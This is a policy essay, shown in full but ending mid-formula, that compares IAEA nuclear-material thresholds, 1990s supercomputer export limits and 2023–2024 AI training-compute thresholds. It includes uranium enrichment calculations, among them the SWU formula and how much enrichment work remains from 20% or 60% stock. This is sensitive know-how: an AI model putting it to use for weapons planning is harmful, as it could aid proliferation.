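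Within a few months in 2003, the government cut its estimate of the plutonium missing from the nearby Tokai reprocessing plant from 206 kg to 59 kg, which was still more than seven SQs. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes since 1977, and the science ministry blamed a calculation error and denied that any plutonium had been lost or taken away. The government now estimated that 106 kg was in liquid waste and 12 kg in the metal shells of spent fuel, and that 29 kg had decayed. Lyman questioned how it could give such precise figures for material so hard to measure. The IAEA confirmed that there had been measurement errors but, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

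None of these cases proves a theft, and accounting sometimes reveals problems that other systems miss. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a pipe leaked for months until about 190 kg of plutonium had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The accountants gave the first warning in March 2005, when the faulty safety instruments had still not revealed the leak. But the anomaly had gone unnoticed for eight months, while the goal for separated plutonium is detection within one month.

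### How the effort to produce an SQ fell

The main change on the uranium side has been in the effort needed to enrich it. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). To calculate it, they compare the material that leaves a plant with the material that enters it:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V measures how far the two isotopes have been separated. It is zero for an even mixture and increases towards either pure isotope.

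Making one SQ at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting with uranium that is already enriched takes much less work. The last column below is for a plant that would need one year to make one SQ from natural uranium.

| Enrichment of the starting material | Share of the work still to do | Time at the same plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 100% | 1 year |
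| 3.67% | 36% | about 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | about 5 weeks |
| 60% | 2% | about 9 days |

This is because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% there are about 26, at 20% four, and at 60% fewer than one. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. In 2004, NPEC, an American nonproliferation group, gave a lower figure than the table's, saying that a state starting from fresh reactor fuel would need about one-fifth of the effort.

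Technology has also reduced the electricity needed for each SWU. Gaseous diffusion took roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while modern centrifuges take about 50. The electricity for one SQ has therefore fallen from about 13.5 million kilowatt-hours to 270,000, about as much as 25 American households use in a year. The AI counterpart is algorithmic efficiency, although better centrifuges don't reduce the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs.

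A diffusion plant was hard to hide because of its size and power supply. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller. Lyman reported in 2005 that the IAEA's head of safeguards did not expect inspectors to find every secret site, despite the wider access that many states had granted. Laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to excite only one isotope, could make plants smaller still. Developers have worked on it since the 1970s, but it has not replaced centrifuges.

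### Iran: the same 25 kg, from a year to weeks

Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon. It depends on how much material a weapon is assumed to need, the size and enrichment of the existing stock, and the number and quality of the centrifuges. If analysts assumed 3 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25 kg, the enrichment work in every estimate would fall to about an eighth.

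Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% and to keep no more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium. That amount at 3.67% contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of an SQ. The deal also limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges of its oldest type at its main plant, each capable of a little under one SWU a year. Their combined yearly capacity was close to the work needed to produce one SQ, allowing for the small stock. The Obama administration estimated the breakout time under the deal at about a year, up from two to three months before it.

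The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later installed better centrifuges and enriched to higher levels. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The IAEA's threshold was still 25 kg, but Iran could reach it sooner because its centrifuges were more capable and it had already done most of the work needed to enrich its stock to weapon grade. Breakout estimates leave out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon.

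Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's more exact figure was 440.9 kg, as Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, which weighed almost twenty times as much but would have amounted to only 4.2 SQs if all of it had been at 3.67%.

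The IAEA has been unable to verify either stock since the attacks. In November 2026 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material was and what had happened to it, more than a year earlier. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material. By then about 17 months had passed since the attacks, while the agency normally aims to detect any diversion of such HEU within one month.

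Inspectors also lack information about the centrifuges. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Any current estimate of Iran's breakout time therefore depends on guesses about both the stock and the centrifuges.

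The political dispute is now about inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites, which a smaller SQ would not change. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of American attack, though it has let inspectors visit its power reactor at Bushehr. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. At a board meeting two months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

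### The dispute over the 20% line

The IAEA's 20% line between indirect-use and direct-use uranium has become more important because several companies are designing reactors that use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. The fuel allows smaller reactor cores and less frequent refuelling.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel argued that a state could use HALEU in a weapon without enriching it further. They proposed an enrichment limit of 10% to 12% for power reactors and called for a new review of the security risks. Lyman wrote about the subject again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, drawing on a declassified cable. Moore called that article excellent and objected only to its loose definition of the SQ.

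The case for keeping the 20% line depends largely on weight. A critical mass of uranium enriched to 20% is about fourteen times as heavy as one enriched to 90%, based on figures from Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues. They accept that a bomb made from uranium at 20% is possible in theory, but it would be enormous. It might be useless on a missile, though a government or terrorist group might have another way to deliver it. The current line also gives reactor builders a clear rule that many countries already follow, and a lower limit would force some builders to redesign their fuel.

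A second objection to the 20% line applies even if nobody builds a bomb directly from HALEU. By the calculation above, a state with uranium just below 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%. Yet the IAEA applies the same SQ and detection goal to this material as to ordinary reactor fuel at 4% or 5%. Stricter inspections could address this risk without a ban on the fuel, but they would make safeguards more expensive.

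The critical mass grows as enrichment falls, and below about 6% enrichment, no amount of uranium metal can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb requires. Ordinary reactor fuel is below this physical limit. Governments decide where to draw the line between 6% and weapon-grade, depending on how large a device they would count as a weapon and how quickly they think a state could enrich the material further.

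## Computer export limits that had to be raised again and again (1979–2006)

The IAEA has kept its quantities unchanged for decades, even as enrichment has become easier. By contrast, between 1992 and 2002 the American government raised its limit on exports of fast computers to countries such as Russia and China almost a thousandfold, from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to 190,000. It did so mainly because machines above the old limit had become too common to control.

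### Why governments controlled fast computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and its predecessors, American companies needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. In the early 1990s the first Bush administration justified the controls on the grounds that fast computers were used to develop nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes and hunt submarines.

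A fast computer lets weapon designers replace some experiments with simulations. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, explains that a country with data from past nuclear tests could use simulations to run fewer further tests and hide its progress. Without such data, computing power is not enough. Speed also matters in codebreaking, where a computer may try one key after another until it finds the right one, and the answer is useful only if it arrives in time.

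Personal computers made the old approach impossible because by the 1980s manufacturers around the world were selling them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT. It then needed a way to tell supercomputers from ordinary machines. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the two main producers, coordinated exports of about ten named models. The rules were unpublished, and manufacturers complained that decisions under them seemed arbitrary. In 1988 the department proposed defining supercomputers by a speed of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, an early supercomputer.

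### How MTOPS worked

CoCom adopted a new measure in 1990, composite theoretical performance, with MTOPS as its unit. It covered other operations as well as floating-point ones and gave less credit for calculations on shorter numbers. For a single processing element, the formula was:

Theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + L/96)

R is the rate in millions of operations per second, and L is the word length, the number of bits in each number the computer handles. The factor in brackets is 1 at 64 bits and two-thirds at 32 bits, so an element that performs 300 million operations a second would score 300 MTOPS with 64-bit numbers and 200 with 32-bit numbers.

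For a machine with several processors, officials added up the processors' scores and applied a discount, because linked processors lose some time exchanging data. McLoughlin and Fergusson give a rating of 6,500 MTOPS for one Intel Itanium chip and 190,000 for a server with 32 of them, which is about nine-tenths of the chips' combined individual ratings of 208,000.

An official could calculate the rating from the hardware specifications without running any software, but it was only a theoretical maximum. Intel's Paragon, a machine with many processors, sustained only 40–50% of its peak rate when engineers used it to turn radar signals into images.

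### From 195 to 190,000

The United States and Japan agreed on a limit of 195 MTOPS in June 1991, and the Commerce Department published the definition in the Federal Register in February 1992. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would only agree to 1,500.

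In January 1996 the American government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4 could buy practically none. Most of the dispute concerned tier 3, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the following sequence of limits, the first two of which applied before the tiers existed.

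| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (in force from March) | 190,000 |

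On average, the limit doubled about once a year. The last limit equaled the rating of the 32-processor Itanium server, a popular configuration that manufacturers were about to sell in large numbers. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 supercomputer limit.

Meanwhile, some computers had reached buyers the controls were meant to stop. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a dealer in Hong Kong.

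In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials to check afterwards where it was. To raise the notice level, the president had to send Congress a report on the foreign availability of such computers, their military uses and the effect on national security. Officials soon fell behind on the checks, and in January 2002 a Commerce official put the backlog at about 700, including some for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

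### When a limit is worth keeping

Goodman and colleagues argued that such a limit still made sense only if some dangerous use required a fast computer, some hostile country could pursue that use, and governments could control the computers it required. A limit is therefore worth keeping only while some dangerous use requires a computer faster than the fastest one governments cannot control.

To find the most powerful computer whose export could not be controlled, the study looked at size, price, units sold, sales through dealers and how easily a customer could upgrade. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a machine with two processors for $128,000 and a version with the maximum of 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small version, which was below the export limit, and later add processors without telling the manufacturer. The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable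 about two years after they went on sale.

The study estimated what dangerous uses required by asking American engineers for the least powerful computer that would do the job. The engineers were used to asking for more power, so their answers were partly subjective. The study also had only about three months, and most of its data on some 700 military applications came from existing databases. It found one group of demanding uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The two groups included submarine detection, military weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles.

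| Year | Strongest uncontrollable machine (MTOPS) | Margin below the 7,000 group | Margin below the 10,000 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 (projected) | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 (projected) | 7,600 | none | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 (projected) | more than 16,000 | none | none |

On these figures, a limit meant to protect the first group stopped being useful in 1997. The projection for 1997 was fairly firm because it described machines manufacturers were already introducing in 1995.

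The two oldest reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, had failed the test even earlier. The first atomic bombs were designed with mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run fairly good weapon simulations. Codebreakers could use groups of ordinary computers. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, and its senior computer scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A country trying to copy the aircraft would have found the materials harder than the calculations.

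The 1996 limits only partly met the test. The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers was just below the level needed for the first group of uses and would work for about a year. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half the rating of the most powerful uncontrollable machine, so it could not reliably stop those buyers from getting such machines. It could still lead officials to review individual sales, which Goodman and colleagues considered a reasonable purpose for a low limit.

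A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". New uses kept appearing at higher speeds, but few were both extremely important and within reach of a hostile country. The most demanding use that McLoughlin and Fergusson list from the two studies is processing signals from several lines of underwater microphones towed by a ship, which needs at least 120,000 MTOPS. If the 32-processor servers of 2002 were really uncontrollable, no use on that list still passed the test.

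### Ordinary machines in groups

A buyer can also get around a limit on each machine's speed by connecting several slower machines. In the 1980s India had a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but export conditions kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by combining commercially available processors, and in 1992 they introduced a 64-processor computer called the Param 8600. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, France and Germany.

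How much a group of linked computers can do depends on the problem. Codebreaking is easy to divide because each machine can try a different set of keys without waiting for the others. In weather forecasting, the air in one region affects the next, so the processors have to keep exchanging results. The networks that linked workstations in 1995 were ten to a hundred times worse at exchanging data than the connections inside a supercomputer. For many uses, though, groups of up to about 16 workstations could match more tightly integrated machines.

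Goodman and colleagues therefore left such groups out when calculating the strongest uncontrollable machine, so their dates for when the gap closed may be too late for problems that are easy to divide. About two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run adequately on linked machines that nobody could control. Governments could have restricted fast network equipment instead, but critics pointed out that it was fairly cheap and that other countries sold it too.

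### GAO's criticism and the government's answer

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, questioned the evidence for raising the limits. Its September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. These findings weakened the argument that foreign rivals would replace American sellers. They weakened the Stanford test less, because the machines that Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable were mostly American products that buyers could obtain through dealers or upgrade themselves.

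GAO also told Congress in 2000 that the executive branch had not explained which security interests were at stake at each performance level, or how countries of concern could benefit from the computers. GAO could not assess the 1999 increase in the limit because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable." Without agreement on which uses were dangerous, nobody could tell whether those uses required more powerful computers than the ones that could no longer be controlled.

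The government based its answer mainly on the market. In 1998 the Commerce and Defense departments jointly presented the second Stanford study, and Commerce highlighted its finding that computer technology was evolving at "an astounding rate". The Clinton administration also rejected inspecting every fast computer exported to China. It thought this would be ineffective and wasteful, according to a statement by the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration that McLoughlin and Fergusson cite.

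In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the law required it. The Bush administration made a similar argument for the next increase. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, the administration's report to Congress predicted that 32-processor servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002 and that other countries would sell them if the United States did not. The report also gave evidence that buyers could link small computers together to rival a supercomputer.

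GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) concluded that the increases to 190,000 "were not adequately justified" and noted that the president's report had concentrated on availability. If a computer is so widely available that it really cannot be controlled, a limit below its rating will not work, however useful the computer may be to an enemy. But the new servers were only just coming onto the market, and the Stanford studies had assumed that a machine could be controlled for about two years after its introduction. On that assumption, the administration raised the limit before control had been lost, though its forecast might have been right.

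Less trade was at stake than the arguments made it seem. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million worth of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods. Industry groups worried more broadly that foreign competitors would take the sales and use the money to pay for research and catch up. Members of Congress who opposed raising the limits thought that a country should not arm its potential enemies even if others might. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1997 requirements.

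### A new measure and a different problem for AI

GAO and two outside reviews recommended abandoning MTOPS around 2001. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that had replaced CoCom, approved a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, adjusts the count for the type of processor, and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of these operations per second. The United States switched to it in 2006. That June, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1997 law. Critics had argued that the switch only replaced one measure of speed with another, while the technology would keep advancing.

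The export limit lost its usefulness mainly because fast hardware became common and buyers could link ordinary machines. Goodman and colleagues also noticed that a given task tends to need less computing as algorithms improve, but they expected the requirements of existing uses to stay fairly stable. They projected that the performance of the most powerful machine whose export could not be controlled would rise by 80% in two years, while the computing needed for each group of dangerous uses would stay the same. In AI, the compute needed for a given capability is also falling quickly. Linking machines is less of a problem for AI thresholds because they limit total computation rather than speed.

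## How governments arrived at 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP (2023–2024)

Between October 2023 and September 2024, President Biden's executive order, a European Union law and a California bill each set a threshold for training compute. All three based the number on the largest AI models of the time. Nobody had measured how much computation makes a model dangerous, whereas the IAEA based its 8 kg threshold on an estimate of the plutonium needed for one bomb.

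### The first proposals

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers and companies soon suggested that governments watch for larger models. Pistillo and colleagues list many of the proposals. In April Jason Matheny, president of the American research institute RAND, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott later suggested 10^26. Microsoft wrote in May that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". In July Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors called for national registries of large models, with a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. In October Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on anything above 10^24 operations.

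Pistillo and colleagues use an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The proposals ranged from about a twentieth of that figure to almost fifty times it. Some of this spread reflects different aims, because reporting is a small burden for a company and a moratorium stops its work. But there was also no agreed level of compute at which models become dangerous, and several proposals used GPT-4 as their starting point instead.

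### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). The section required the Secretary of Commerce to make AI companies report their training plans, how they protected their models against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The subjects for these tests included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

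The reporting duties applied above the following amounts:

- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for a model of any kind
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections

Section 4.2 does not explain these numbers, but the cluster threshold is consistent with the model threshold. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate, it would take about a month. The government would therefore have learned of clusters capable of producing a reportable model in a matter of weeks.

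The numbers were temporary. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace them with technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update those conditions regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and directed a review of the actions taken under it.

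The general threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, the order was aimed at future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that reached 10^26. Such a choice is a precaution, since a model larger than any before it may have abilities that nobody has seen or tested for, and a government may want to hear about it early. This justifies setting the threshold above the largest existing model, but doesn't determine how far above. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would reach five times GPT-4's total about fourteen months after GPT-4.

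The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, because specialised models need less computation and biological weapons were a particular worry. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense. Tools for a single biological task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, take roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many groups can afford to train them. The quality of the data also matters more for these tools, and researchers know less about how they improve with scale. Pistillo and colleagues add that outsiders would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

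### How the European number fell from 10^26 to 10^25

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular. By late 2023, negotiators wanted to place extra duties on the biggest systems without overburdening start-ups, Gulf News reported. They borrowed from European law on large online platforms, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Google (2023) opposed the idea in a position paper that October, calling thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable and recommending a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

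On 28 November the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which negotiated for the member governments, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this draft, regulators would have presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A second test would have covered any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The negotiators had agreed on 10^25 FLOP by 7 December, according to a press report that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

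The threshold had fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in nine days, but the definition behind it stayed the same. Both the draft and the final law define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the negotiators can't have calculated the number from a fixed level of danger. A plausible reason for the change is that no known model had reached 10^26, so a rule for "the most advanced" models would at first have applied to none. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the lower number is meant to "capture the most advanced models".

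Outsiders disagreed about whether any existing model reached 10^25 FLOP. In March 2024, *The European Union AI Act*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, stated that no available model did. In July, Heim and Koessler wrote that Inflection-2 had crossed the threshold, according to its developer's official report, and that several other models probably had too, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both views relied partly on estimates because leading developers had become reluctant to publish their training compute figures.

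### How Article 51 works

The 10^25 FLOP threshold appears in Article 51 of the Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. Under the November draft, a provider that failed to convince the Commission would have kept the classification and all the duties that come with it.

The European Commission's criteria for designating models below the threshold include test results, access to tools and the number of users. The draft's figure of 10,000 business users is now one consideration among these and no longer triggers the duties by itself.

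The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts under powers in the original law. The Parliament and the Council can block such an act, but they don't have to pass a new law. The Commission could also add thresholds. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission is required to update the threshold when necessary.

The law doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Its stated aim is to reflect "the state of the art", and Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should follow the largest models. If those models kept growing fourfold a year, the threshold would have to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months. But the law also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update, and these are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger. A threshold that rises with the largest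 models stops covering the largest models of a few years earlier, even if they are still just as dangerous. Nuclear inspectors don't face this choice, because the amount of plutonium in one bomb doesn't depend on the size of the largest stockpile.

Article 51's wording could cause a smaller problem because it counts only floating-point operations, while the American order also counted integer operations. Almost all AI training used floating-point arithmetic in 2024, but Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write just "operations" in case that changed.

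Providers have to work out for themselves whether their models are above the threshold, as Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reported after the deal. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, assume they can do this early, because developers have to reserve computing resources before a large training run.

### What the numbers meant in money

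In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculated what a company would spend before it reached each threshold. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He assumed that a developer rented Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour each and got 40% of their theoretical speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second:

2 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

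10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours, or about $69.4 million

He then added 50% for software faults and other failures, which brought the estimates to about $104 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. With the older A100 chip, 10^26 operations cost $119 million before adding anything for failures. By the same method, training a biological model to the American threshold of 10^23 would have cost about $100,000.

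The Commission's cost estimate for a 10^25 FLOP training run was higher than Clark's, at tens of millions of euros. The assumed number format could explain much of the gap. Clark used the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers, but many developers trained with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. At the 16-bit speed, his estimate would double to about $21 million. He also counted only the rent of the chips for one run, leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

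Clark concluded that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In its 2024 document, the Commission still counted only "a handful of companies" developing such models, but acknowledged that this could change.

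### California's cost test

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 with the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed added a condition that the computation must have cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of a covered model if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

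By Clark's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024 cost $69 million without failures and $104 million with them, so the bill's compute and cost thresholds were close together. At the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite, $100 million would buy four times as much computation after a little over four years, and a model trained with 2 or 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer meet the cost condition. That condition would have protected smaller companies from a burden that grew as chips got cheaper. But it would also have allowed more computation without duties while better algorithms were making each operation more productive.

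Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to that kind of objection by arguing that a regulator should use compute only to decide which models to examine. They think that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties that depend on it should be. A company that crosses the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

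A first filter has to be easy to measure and available early, which rules out several measures that might track danger better. The number of users isn't known until after release. A regulator could count a model's parameters, but some designs have many more parameters without being more capable, and a developer can remove some from a finished model with little loss. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would track capability more closely, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it, and a regulator would need confidential information to check it. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now.

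A training compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses fewer operations to stay below it will usually get a weaker model with the same methods and data.

The filter also exempts most developers. By mid-2024, more than 200 models had been trained with over 10^23 operations, up from two in 2017, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A general threshold at that level would have overwhelmed regulators with reports about models that had not posed extreme risks. At 10^26, only companies able to spend about $100 million had to report. The claim that thresholds spare small developers is weaker for the European threshold of 10^25, if Clark was right about how many firms could afford a training run of that size.

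### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that compute is only loosely related to risk and that the relationship keeps changing. Much of the evidence for her view appears in papers that defend thresholds.

Heim and Koessler accept that the relationship between training compute and risk is loose. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, then rose again as they grew further. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, so a small increase in compute may bring a large change in capability. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which training compute doesn't measure.

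Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons why the relationship between training compute and performance changes. They say refinements after the main training run can improve performance as much as a thirtyfold increase in training compute would, while Heim and Koessler cite a twentyfold increase. With a thirtyfold gain, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold. Developers can also reach the same performance with less training by using more inference compute, the operations needed to run a finished model, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. Small models were also improving quickly, and some, such as Microsoft's Phi-3, matched much larger ones in certain respects.

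Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that the thresholds are meant only as a filter, and misdescribes the laws that use them. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time on tests and paperwork, and under European law the developer can argue for an exemption. They also doubt that later improvements let a model overtake one trained with many times more compute, because the larger model can usually benefit from the same improvements.

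This is a good answer for harmless models that the threshold catches by mistake, but a weaker one for dangerous models that it misses, because nobody examines a model below the threshold. Regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements, as Heim and Koessler suggest, but more developers would then have to report. The EU can designate a smaller model, though the Commission first has to find out that it is dangerous. Under the interim rules in Biden's order, developers did not have to report a general-purpose model below 10^26 FLOP.

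Besides selecting models for examination, the European law requires providers above 10^25 FLOP to reduce systemic risks and protect their models against theft. Heim and Koessler want the codes of practice, which spell out these duties, to make the precautions depend on test results. If the codes don't, whether a company has to take costly measures will depend on a threshold that its defenders call very crude, and Hooker's objection will apply in full.

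Even if it is called a filter, the threshold will go out of date unless regulators change the number in time. How often they must do so depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

### 8 kg beside 10^26

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers estimate training compute from either hardware use or the model's architecture (European Commission, 2025). Either way, the provider supplies the figures, whereas nuclear inspectors take their own measurements.

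| | 8 kg of plutonium (IAEA) | 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110) | 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | The weight of plutonium | Integer and floating-point operations in training | Floating-point operations in training |
| The danger it was derived from | One nuclear explosive, by a UN estimate of 1967 | None; about five times GPT-4's estimated total | None; roughly the level of the largest models of 2023 |
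| Who can revise it | The IAEA, in practice with its member states' agreement | The Secretary of Commerce, until the order's revocation in January 2025 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| How the count is checked | Inspectors weigh, sample and seal the material and compare it with the operator's records | Companies report to the government, which also learns where large clusters are | Providers estimate it from hardware use or model architecture and notify the Commission |

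## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen (2012–2026)

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training method yields per unit of training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of its improvement range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that needed 10^26 operations would need 10^25 after about two years at the slowest of these rates, or about seven months at the fastest.

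### Effective compute and the drift formula

The improvement comes from many separate inventions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 that went into pretraining two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. One is the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models have used since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Others are better ways to cut text into tokens or to adjust the parameters during training.

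Some of the 36 save time or money without reducing the number of operations needed. FlashAttention, for example, produces mathematically the same result while moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. It makes a run of 10^26 FLOP cheaper without lowering its FLOP count.

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes T0 operations at the start then takes, after t years,

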